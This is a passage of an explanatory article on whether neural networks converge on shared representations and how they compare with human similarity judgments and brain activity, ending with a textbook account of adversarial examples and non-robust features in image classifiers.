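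They then tested whether the trend had continued in 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend, and the line fitted to the older models predicted their similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured capability by next-word prediction or a test of common sense. They used only one family of vision models, so similarity might rise further if both the language and vision models improved. Still, convergence was expected to increase with capability, and on these tests it has stopped well short of a close match.

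### Broad agreement and fine detail

To find out what the two kinds of model share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose labels show which pictures belong to the same category. They had a language model describe the pictures and compared the arrangements using RSA and CKA, after calibration.

| | CKA | RSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision and language models, as a share of the score between two vision models | 83–92% | 51–58% |

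CKA is higher because it mostly reflects the broadest differences among the pictures. When the researchers kept only the three directions in which each model's activity varied most, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding the other directions lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same kind had similar activity along these other directions, so the directions were not noise.

One result does not fit well with Koepke and colleagues' view that the models agree on categories and differ within them. RSA calculated separately inside each category reached 77–85% of the score between vision models, about the same as RSA between the average positions of the categories (0.79 against at least 0.94). The ordering of all the pictures together showed a larger gap. So the two kinds of model seem to share some detail within categories, such as which dogs look alike, and their agreements and differences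 may not divide neatly by category.

Six language models from different families agreed closely with each other, with RSA scores of 0.94–0.98 for the order of descriptions within a category. This counts against the prediction that networks with similar outputs usually differ inside, because RSA can detect at least some such differences. In the earlier example of the symmetric hill, a network that computes |x| represents the positions −0.5 and 0.5 as identical, but one with separate rules for left and right keeps them apart. If language models broke up their concepts in different ways, their scores should be lower. The models could still all break up their concepts in the same way, and descriptions of pictures cover only part of what a language model represents.

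The larger collections also led Koepke and colleagues to reinterpret Gröger and colleagues' result, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is the same broad agreement that CKA measures, so the contrast between local and global agreement is not very informative.

### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem with Gröger and colleagues' contrast between the mutual nearest-neighbour score and CKA. The nearest-neighbour score is local and records only which items are linked, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The contrast therefore changed both the scale of the comparison and whether it used numerical similarities.

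You and colleagues separated them with a global score that ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the six-item example, each tree is a chain:

- Network A: cat – dog – wolf – mop – broom – bucket
- Network B: wolf – cat – dog – mop – bucket – broom

The chains have two of their five links in common, cat–dog and broom–bucket, so the score is 0.4.

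On the same 204 pairs of models, this global score generally rose with capability after calibration, as did the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are linked at both scales.

The close match may partly result from how a minimum spanning tree is constructed. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. In network A, they make up four of the five, and the fifth, wolf–mop, joins the animals to the cleaning equipment. The tree is global in that it connects every item, but much of its score comes from close neighbours.

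You and colleagues then checked distances by giving each shared link a weight:

w = exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a and b are the lengths of the link in the two networks, adjusted for the overall size of each space. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is, and is unrelated to the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' calibration. The percentages below show how much of the original score remained.

| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
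| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter test gives lower scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the closer the agreement they required, the less the scores rose with capability, at both scales. But the weights suggest that the distances roughly matched: a typical shared link seems to have differed in length by about 10–20%. The match in distances improves much less with capability than the match in links does.

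All three critical papers find that vision and language models share far more structure than chance would produce, and that the models match much better on which things go together than on exact distances or fine order. None finds that the models have reached a single representation. The papers disagree about whether to call the shared structure local, global or coarse. Gröger et al. and You et al. still see similarity rise with capability, while Koepke et al. found that it levels off in newer language models. These results don't conflict, because the first two studies used the original 1,024 items and older language models.

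These findings favour partial overlap over full convergence, at least between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. They count less against a weaker version of the convergence view, in which networks share broad concepts and each adds its own detail.

### Translating without a dictionary

To compute a similarity score, researchers must know which item in one network corresponds to which in the other. If two networks arrange items similarly, researchers should be able to match the items from the arrangement alone, just as one can match two maps of the same coastline with the place names removed.

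Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. They collected vectors from two models for different sets of a million passages, with no passage in common. They then trained a translator to meet several conditions:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from the target model's own.
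- Translating a vector there and back should return it to where it started.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator on passages it had not seen. For each passage, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for that passage than to its vectors for thousands of others. The table shows how often this was true for four of the twenty combinations they tried.

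| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because both models are built on BERT, an older language model, and Jha and colleagues could match their vectors perfectly on the Wikipedia passages without translation. But Granite and GTR are built on different models, and without translation their vectors could be matched no better than at random. Learning to translate between them from unmatched passages is strong evidence that the two models arrange their vectors in a similar shape.

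The translator, which had learned only from the questions and Wikipedia answers, had limited success with medical records. From Granite to GTE, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones for both medical records and tweets, but for the records this was rarely enough to pick out the right one. Medical records probably resemble each other much more than tweets do, so a small error can match a vector to the wrong patient's record. Similarly, when Koepke and colleagues enlarged their collection, broad agreement remained but fine distinctions were lost.

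Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. They also limit their claim to networks that share the same kind of input and training objective. Within those limits, their result is some of the best evidence for convergence, because the translator had no matched passages to learn from.

### Models of matter and units that recur

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that similarity also increases with performance in scientific models. It compared models on five collections of molecules, materials and proteins. The models' representations were significantly alike, although the models differed in architecture, training task and form of input. The seven materials models in the Imperial College London study described earlier also had similar representations.

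These results suggest that the subject matter can shape representations even without captions or photographs, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. However, chemists chose the molecules and decided which quantities to predict, and the earlier caveat about shared approximations still applies.

Networks would agree more strictly if the same individual units appeared in each of them, as the curve detectors did. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues, which found such units in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. These "Rosetta neurons" respond to the same image patterns in every model, and Huh and colleagues describe them as a common dictionary that the models learned independently. But this doesn't show that most neurons are shared.

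The natural units for comparing language models are the features that sparse autoencoders learn from them, but such comparisons are hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same model learn different sets of features, so a low overlap between two models might reflect differences between the autoencoders more than differences between the models.

Lu and colleagues' survey also shows that similarity depends on how networks learn. In one study, networks that performed well on new examples were more alike across different random starts than networks that had overfitted their training data. This supports the suspicion that the skull network, which was trained only to reproduce one picture, was an extreme case. In another study, networks trained with and without labels had strikingly similar middle layers, but the final layers of those trained with labels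 were organised more by category. Partial overlap predicts this result, since the difference appeared where the two training objectives rewarded different things.

### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks might resemble each other because they learned from the same data, rather than because they captured what the world is like. Quanta Magazine reports that when models are trained on one dataset, the stronger ones may become more alike simply by getting better at picking up its quirks, such as the exaggerated link between dogs and leashes in people's photographs.

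Comparing networks trained on different collections partly tests whether their similarity comes from shared training data. The hybrid networks described earlier joined layers trained on different sets of photographs and still worked well. Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models were also trained on many different collections, but dozens of them came from research on unusual training data, including artificial images. If those were mostly the weaker models, as seems likely, the strong ones may have been more alike partly because they were all trained on ordinary photographs.

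Vision and language models provide a better test because they share no type of input. But their internet training data still overlap, since people post pictures and write about them on the same websites, and photograph and discuss the same things. Koepke and colleagues would expect this overlap to produce agreement on broad categories. They didn't test this by training models on data from separate sources, so it remains an interpretation, though it fits the finding that two vision models are much more alike than a vision model and a language model.

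The items used in the comparison matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the similarity. If the six items were three dogs and three trucks, and k = 2, any two networks that can tell a dog from a truck would match perfectly. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, made a related point to Quanta Magazine: "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?" Phillip Isola accepts that the matter is unsettled, but finds the cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not.

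Networks share more than data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and that designs suited to current computer chips are more likely to succeed. Either factor could make networks alike, and human-like, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

Shared web data cannot easily explain why materials models trained without it represent the periodic table in similar ways. For everyday concepts, though, nobody has yet separated the influence of the world from that of the people who photographed and described it. A more decisive experiment would be to train networks of one design on datasets that overlap to different degrees, and measure whether the similarity of their representations increases with the overlap or with the networks' capability.

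### Why agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Networks can converge completely without becoming more human-like. Suppose that A in the six-item example recorded people's judgments instead of a network's, and a third network, C, arranged the six items exactly as B does. B and C would score 1 against each other on every measure, but each would score only 0.33 against people's judgments when k = 1. If every other network came to match B, the same would be true of them all.

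Low scores between networks are more informative. If a vision model and a language model disagree about which car is most like another, they cannot both match the same human judgment exactly, though each might match a different one. For example, someone looking for a replacement door would compare the cars' makes, while a photographer might compare their poses.

Convergence among networks implies human-like representations only if brains converge on the same representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and predicts from it that language models will match recordings of brain activity better if they are larger, have trained on a wider range of tasks, or have learned from pictures as well as text. Networks might still be converging with each other even if these predictions failed.

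## Whether networks group and compare things as people do

To compare networks with people, researchers need a record of which things people find similar. The largest one comes from an online task in which participants see three photographs, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and pick the one least like the other two. According to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), the photographs have no labels or captions. The instructions don't specify what kind of similarity counts, so the third object provides the context for comparing the other two. A dog and a wolf belong together when the third object is a mop, but if it is a goldfish, the wolf may be the odd one out because the other two are pets.

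The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to test them all. More than 12,000 participants have made 4.7 million judgements, which cover about 0.44% of the triplets.

### From choices to a map of concepts

A method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) turns these choices into a map. It gives each object a list of numbers, one per property, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. For three objects i, j and k, the probability that k is the odd one out is

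P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·x_k) + exp(xⱼ·x_k)]

where xᵢ is the list for object i. This is the same softmax function that linear probes use, applied to the three possible pairs. A hypothetical map with only three properties might look like this.

| | Animal | Found in houses | Shaggy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wolf | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

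The dot product of dog and wolf is 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 3.25. The last column below gives the probabilities with the "animal" property deleted from the map.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Dot product | Probability | Probability without "animal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and wolf | Mop | 3.25 | 78% | 27% |
| Dog and mop | Wolf | 1.5 | 14% | 45% |
| Wolf and mop | Dog | 1 | 8% | 27% |

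Deleting "animal" makes the wolf the most likely odd one out, because the dog and the mop are both found in houses. Deleting "shaggy" instead would change nothing, since all three are equally shaggy. Researchers use such deletions to find out which property mattered most for a choice.

SPoSE starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, while pushing most of the numbers towards zero. Researchers name each dimension only afterwards, by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it. The map made from people's choices has 66 dimensions and predicts 64.1% of the choices it was not fitted to. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no map could score much above 67%, because people often disagree about the same triplet.

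### Similar categories, different weights

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to two early commercial models. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the photographs, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs themselves. The researchers collected about 4.7 million choices from each model and built a 66-dimensional map from them.

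The models' maps had much the same categories as people's. Du and colleagues took 1,112 objects from 18 categories, such as food and vehicles, and checked whether each object lay closest to the average position of its own category. This was true of 83.4% of objects in GPT-3.5's map, 78.3% in Gemini's and 87.1% in people's, compared with about 10% by chance. All three maps had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people's map had separate dimensions for white, red and black things, and for tubular ones. The models' maps had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, that people seemed to include in broader ones.

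In the same study, GPT-3.5's map predicted 56.7% of the model's own choices on new triplets, and Gemini's predicted 63.4%. These figures show how consistently each model chose, not how closely its choices matched people's. A system that sorted everything by weight would also score high, because its choices would be consistent.

Du and colleagues tested how closely the similarities among 48 objects in two open models matched those in people. They measured the similarities in the models twice, once from the models' choices and once directly from their activity.

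| Correlation with people's similarities | From choices | From activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL (text and pictures) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 |

When Qwen2-VL was asked to compare objects, its answers organized them in a more human-like way than its overall internal activity did. One likely reason is that the activity also encodes information irrelevant to the comparison, such as an object's position in the picture. Studies that use only a model's answers may therefore overstate how human-like its internal representations are.

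In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Because VGG-16 cannot answer questions, they inferred its choices from its internal activity. For each of 20 million image triplets, they treated the pair whose activations in the second-to-last layer had the largest dot product as the most similar. The resulting map had 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for a map made from people's choices by the same method. The similarities in the two maps correlated at 0.55.

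Two raters then judged what each dimension was about, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is or what it is for. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or combined visual and semantic content. Other networks also had more visual or mixed dimensions than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, but it remained despite CLIP's training on captions.

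Even dimensions with the same name differed between the network and people. VGG-16 had one that people labelled as animal-related, and the usual checks supported such labels. When Mahner and colleagues generated artificial pictures to push a dimension as high as possible, the pictures fitted its label. But a direct comparison with people's animal dimension showed that the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and wire mesh, perhaps because many of its training photographs showed animals behind bars. A feature can pass the usual checks for a human label and still cover different things from the human concept, which is a reason for caution about the labels on sparse autoencoders' entries too.

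People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. Both might pick the mop as the odd one out, people because it isn't an animal and the network because of its colour. But Mahner and colleagues point out that people may also rely mostly on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance. The odd-one-out task gives people time to think about what the objects are, so it may compare a network's vision with people's considered judgement.

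### Typical and unusual members

People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with the results of classic psychology experiments on such judgements. The models' broad categories matched people's well, but the models were much worse at capturing which members people find typical.

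Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. An efficient set of categories has few groups and loses little detail about what is in them. By that standard, the models' categories were more efficient than people's. But the measure leaves out what the categories are for, so people's lower efficiency need not be a fault. For example, someone who keeps chickens has a use for a category of animals that eat chickens, even though foxes, hawks and rats have little else in common.

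*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that language models placed typical and concrete things closer to where people place them, and did worse on words with several meanings. They also matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that vision models, by contrast, represented food and animals well but did badly on royal and sports-related objects. There seems to be no single set of concepts that networks in general share with people.

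### What makes a language model's comparisons more human-like

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" They built a map from each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to fit people's map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in people's map the model's map explained.

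Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in many ways, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

| Ingredient | Likeness to people, considered alone | With the other ingredients held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training to follow instructions | Higher | Higher, the strongest effect |
| Wider layers | Higher | Higher |
| Ability to process longer texts | Higher | Higher |
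| More parameters | Higher | No clear effect |
| More training text | Higher | No clear effect |
| Training on pictures as well as text | No clear effect | Lower |

The result for pictures is shaky because few of the models had trained on pictures. As for the result for instructions, training a model to follow instructions may reorganise its concepts, as Studdiford and colleagues suggest, or it may only teach the model to answer the question asked. In the second case, a model without this training might have the same concepts but answer less reliably, which would scramble its map. Comparing the models' activity before and after the training would help to separate these explanations.

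In the few model families with published versions from different stages of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had little effect on how closely models matched people in grouping and comparing things. This mildly supports the convergence view, since such training does not reward a model for keeping human concepts.

If the convergence hypothesis is right, more capable models should also match people better. Broadly they do, with a correlation of 0.74 between similarity to people and scores on BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that the researchers added for comparison, matched people less well than some open models with far lower scores. FastText did notably well, though it is a small, older system that gives each word a single fixed vector and can't hold a conversation. So a model doesn't need to be very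 capable to learn a good part of how people group things like lions, banjos and cars. It can learn this from which words appear together, much as Huh and colleagues' derivation from co-occurrence would suggest.

Language models can learn some human-like judgements of similarity from text alone. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar colours, sounds and other sensations were. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which people arrange musical pitches. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise reports that concepts learned from text alone predict people's judgements.

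Language models match people less closely on what people learn through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 concepts with those of language models. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely on properties such as emotion but less closely on those related to the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. The gains extended to touch, which images convey only indirectly. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern. The benefit from images seems to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that pictures made models slightly less human-like, though the two studies covered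 different properties and models.

### Whether the likeness has to be trained in

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements to find out where vision models depart from people. Some triplets contained things from broadly different categories, some contained three things from the same category, and some tested whether a model could find the boundary between categories. The researchers then trained the models to judge more as people do, in three steps:

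1. They fitted a linear transformation of a large vision model's representations to people's choices on THINGS. The resulting "teacher" made the human choice on 61.7% of test triplets, close to the 66.7% that disagreement among people allows.
2. The teacher judged new triplets of photographs from ImageNet.
3. The researchers trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The table shows how often the models picked the same odd one out as most participants did.

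| Comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary between categories | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model's score can exceed the level of agreement between people because the model learns their average judgement, while each participant's judgements also reflect individual quirks.

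Before this training, an ordinary image classifier scored 36.1% on comparisons between broad categories, hardly better than guessing, although classifiers did very well at category boundaries. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This goes against the simplest version of partial overlap, in which networks match people best on broad distinctions, but it fits the version in which differences come from the training objective. Training had rewarded the classifier for telling a lizard from a pineapple, but not for placing the lizard closer to a dog than to a pineapple. DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored 57.4%.

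The method also suggests that the models already represented most of the distinctions needed to match people's judgements. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the directions in a representation, but it cannot add a distinction that isn't there. In the example of the dog, the wolf and the mop, it could double the weight of "animal" only if the map already included that property. A transformation with enough adjustable numbers might memorise people's choices, as a powerful probe can memorise random labels. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that transformations fitted to one set of human judgements also improved the match on two others. The models therefore seem to differ from people largely in how much weight they give each property.

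After the training made their arrangement more human, models recognised new categories from a single example better in 32 of 40 tests, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen to fool classifiers. Ordinary training had not produced this arrangement by 2025. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about the same as the better vision models had before the extra training, or slightly higher. A defender of convergence could still take the gains from the training as a sign that the human arrangement is the better one and that stronger networks will develop it.

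E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach newer models people's reasons as well as their choices. For each triplet, they deleted the 66 human dimensions one at a time to find the one that mattered most. A language model turned that dimension into a written explanation, and the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and pictures, to produce the explanation and then the choice. They tested the trained models on about 450,000 new triplets, where the highest possible score is 68.7% because people disagree with one another.

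| Size of Qwen3-VL | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The low scores for immediate answers may reveal little about the models' concepts. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that always picking the same position scored 39% in its odd-one-out test, and several small models did almost exactly that. When Qwen3-VL reasoned before answering, it covered 54–62% of the distance from guessing to the highest possible score, without any training on human judgements. Such training raised this to about two thirds, and the largest version gained least. Much of the likeness to people is therefore present before this training, and reasoning helps bring it out.

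Telling the 4-billion version which dimension mattered lowered its score from 53.4% to 49.0%, and giving it all 66 dimensions to choose from left it at 52.7%. A model can evidently have information about a property without giving it the weight that people do. The benefits for other tasks were also less clear than in the vision models, since the trained versions improved by 3–4 points on one general test and did slightly worse on another.

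It is doubtful that the models learned people's reasons, since nobody asked the participants why they chose as they did. The explanations come from a statistical map that identifies a single dimension even when several mattered, and E and colleagues acknowledge that some of the explanations contain errors.

### Fitting a network to a brain

People may not know why they find two things similar, so some researchers compare networks with brain activity instead. A functional MRI scanner (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are busy, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, used recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They gave the same photographs to a range of vision models and compared each model with the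 brain as follows:

1. They summarised the model's activity for each photograph as 300 numbers, z, along the directions in which it varied most.
2. For each voxel, they looked for weights w that predicted its response y as a weighted sum, w · z, of those numbers. They chose the weights that made Σ(y − w · z)² + λ|w|² as small as possible. The second term keeps the weights small, which stops them from fitting noise.
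3. They used the weights to predict the voxel's response to photographs that they had held back, and calculated R².

Even a perfect model would not reach an R² of 1, because a voxel responds a little differently each time the same person sees the same photograph. The noise ceiling is the highest R² possible given this noise. If 40% of the variation in a voxel's response recurs when the photographs are repeated, the ceiling is 0.40, and a network with an R² of 0.24 has reached 60% of it.

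In higher visual areas such as the extrastriate and fusiform body areas, which respond strongly to human bodies, the median model reached about 60% of the ceiling, though individual models varied a good deal. This is a close match for networks never trained on brain data, but it leaves two fifths of the predictable response unexplained. The test is also lenient because the fitting sets new weights for every voxel. Like a linear probe, it can succeed when the information is present but has little weight in the network itself. The odd-one-out studies found that networks and people differ most in how much weight they give to different information.

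RSA avoids this problem because it involves no fitting. Du and colleagues used it and report strong alignment between the models' maps and several brain areas specialised for bodies, faces and places. E and colleagues report that their training brought Qwen3-VL's activity closer to people's brain activity. But their brain maps cannot show any loss, because they set every decrease to nearly zero before drawing the maps. They say the decreases were tiny.

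People's representations of sights and words seem to match each other more closely than those of vision and language models do. In *Representations in vision and language converge*, 63 participants judged the similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of 100 captions describing them. The two sets of judgements agreed, and both predicted much the same pattern of brain responses to the scenes. Networks trained to turn images into a language model's vectors explained the judgements better than networks trained to classify images. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that people weigh meaning more heavily than classifiers do.

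### Whether better networks are more like brains

If brains and networks are converging on the same representations, networks that perform better should also predict brain activity better. Yu and colleagues found that the models that classified photographs most accurately tended to match both the brain and each other more closely. Accuracy and both kinds of match were associated with a lower local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which an item differs from its closest neighbours. If a network arranged its representations of dogs along a single line from small to large, their local dimension would be one. Larger models with more training data had lower local dimensions, which might explain why they agree more, though the evidence is correlational.

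Linsley and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend, with image classifiers becoming worse at predicting activity in higher visual cortex as their classification accuracy rose. The classifiers had come to rely on different parts of the image from those that drove the neurons, and training them to use the features that people use reversed the decline. The two studies used different models and different kinds of recording, which could account for the conflict. Linsley and colleagues used recordings of neurons in monkeys, whereas the other study used fMRI, in which each voxel pools the activity of many neurons and may miss details on which accurate classifiers and brains differ. Until somebody tests the same models against both kinds of recording, it is unsafe to conclude that networks become more brain-like as they become more accurate.

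Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, found no significant link between brain-likeness and accuracy among 30 vision models, with a correlation of 0.27. With so few models, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. They also used an unusual measure, comparing the wiring patterns inside the models with those of brains at rest. This measure concerns how a system routes information and provides little evidence about its concepts.

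In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a network can predict brain activity without working as the brain does. In natural photographs, many properties occur together. Suppose a voxel responds to the shape of the human body, and a network has learned to detect woven cloth. Most people in photographs wear clothes, so the network's cloth detector will predict the voxel's response quite well, even for new photographs of the same kind. A high share of the noise ceiling can't rule this out. Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers should run controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do, and that networks often fail to reproduce the results. In this example, researchers could use pictures of a coat on a hanger and a naked swimmer to distinguish a response to cloth from a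 response to bodies.

Defenders of these networks as models of vision reply that a network makes a definite prediction for any image, which most psychological theories cannot do, so researchers can at least find out where it is wrong. They add that a failed test counts against the particular network tested, and that another with different training may pass. They also argue that controlled experiments use simplified images, so a theory that explains all of the results might still not explain how people recognise a dog in a park. These are good reasons to keep building and testing such models, but they don't answer the point about cloth and bodies. That requires images that separate the two properties, or metamers, which are images that look different to people but produce nearly the same activity in a network.

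## Whether networks rely on cues that people do not use

Like the cloth detector, a classifier may get the right answer from cues that people ignore. Researchers can rarely detect this with ordinary photographs, so they alter images or create new ones in which those cues indicate a different answer from the cues that people use.

### How a faint change flips a label

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel in an image of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The classifier GoogLeNet then classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

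Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a simple classifier takes grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, 0.1 for half of the pixels and −0.1 for the other half, and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog". In most pictures the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and one photograph of a dog scores 3. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.007.

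| Change to the photograph | Score | Probability of "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 95% |
| Every pixel moves by 0.007, up or down at random | about 3 | about 95% |
| Every pixel moves by 0.007 in the direction that lowers the score | −4 | 2% |

In the last row, each pixel lowers the score by only 0.0007, but there are 10,000 pixels, so the score falls by 7. In general, the score can change by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.07.

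For a deep network, the attacker works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then brightens or darkens each one to raise the error. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

This account fits simple classifiers better than deep ones. A ReLU network behaves like one weighted sum only while the same neurons stay active. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the set of active neurons usually differs between an image and its adversarial version, and that networks behave less linearly in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The account also doesn't explain why a network would have weights that an attacker can exploit in this way.

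### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights are there because they help. Photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the right label, and training rewards a classifier for using them. To test this, they built a training set in which only such patterns could be of any use:

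1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and picked another category, for example "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat".
3. They stored it under the label "cat". To a person it looked like a mislabelled dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but such pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

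In one version they picked the new category at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, under which every dog was labelled a cat, for instance. A network that learned the visible shapes in this second version would call dogs "cats" and do worse than random guessing on ordinary photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
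| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something about real cats from pictures in which people see no cats.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. With two categories, y = 1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over all pictures x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. For example, an ear detector with an average of 0.6 is robust if faint changes can lower the average by at most 0.2, because 0.4 remains. A fine-grained pattern with an average of 0.5 is useful, but it is not robust if faint changes can lower the average by 1.2,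 to −0.7, because it then indicates the wrong animal on average.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a network that resisted attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network, so the vulnerability to attacks comes at least partly from the data.

Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on altered pictures made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the pictures. On this account, the networks share cues that people do not use, just as two classifiers might both recognise sweaters by a texture that people do not notice.

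### Real patterns or artefacts

Other researchers soon found limits to this explanation. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, traces of visible features leak into the altered pictures and account for a small part of the accuracy. This leakage can't easily explain the result with the fixed rule, where visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just flaws in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that many adversarial examples are not flaws of this kind.

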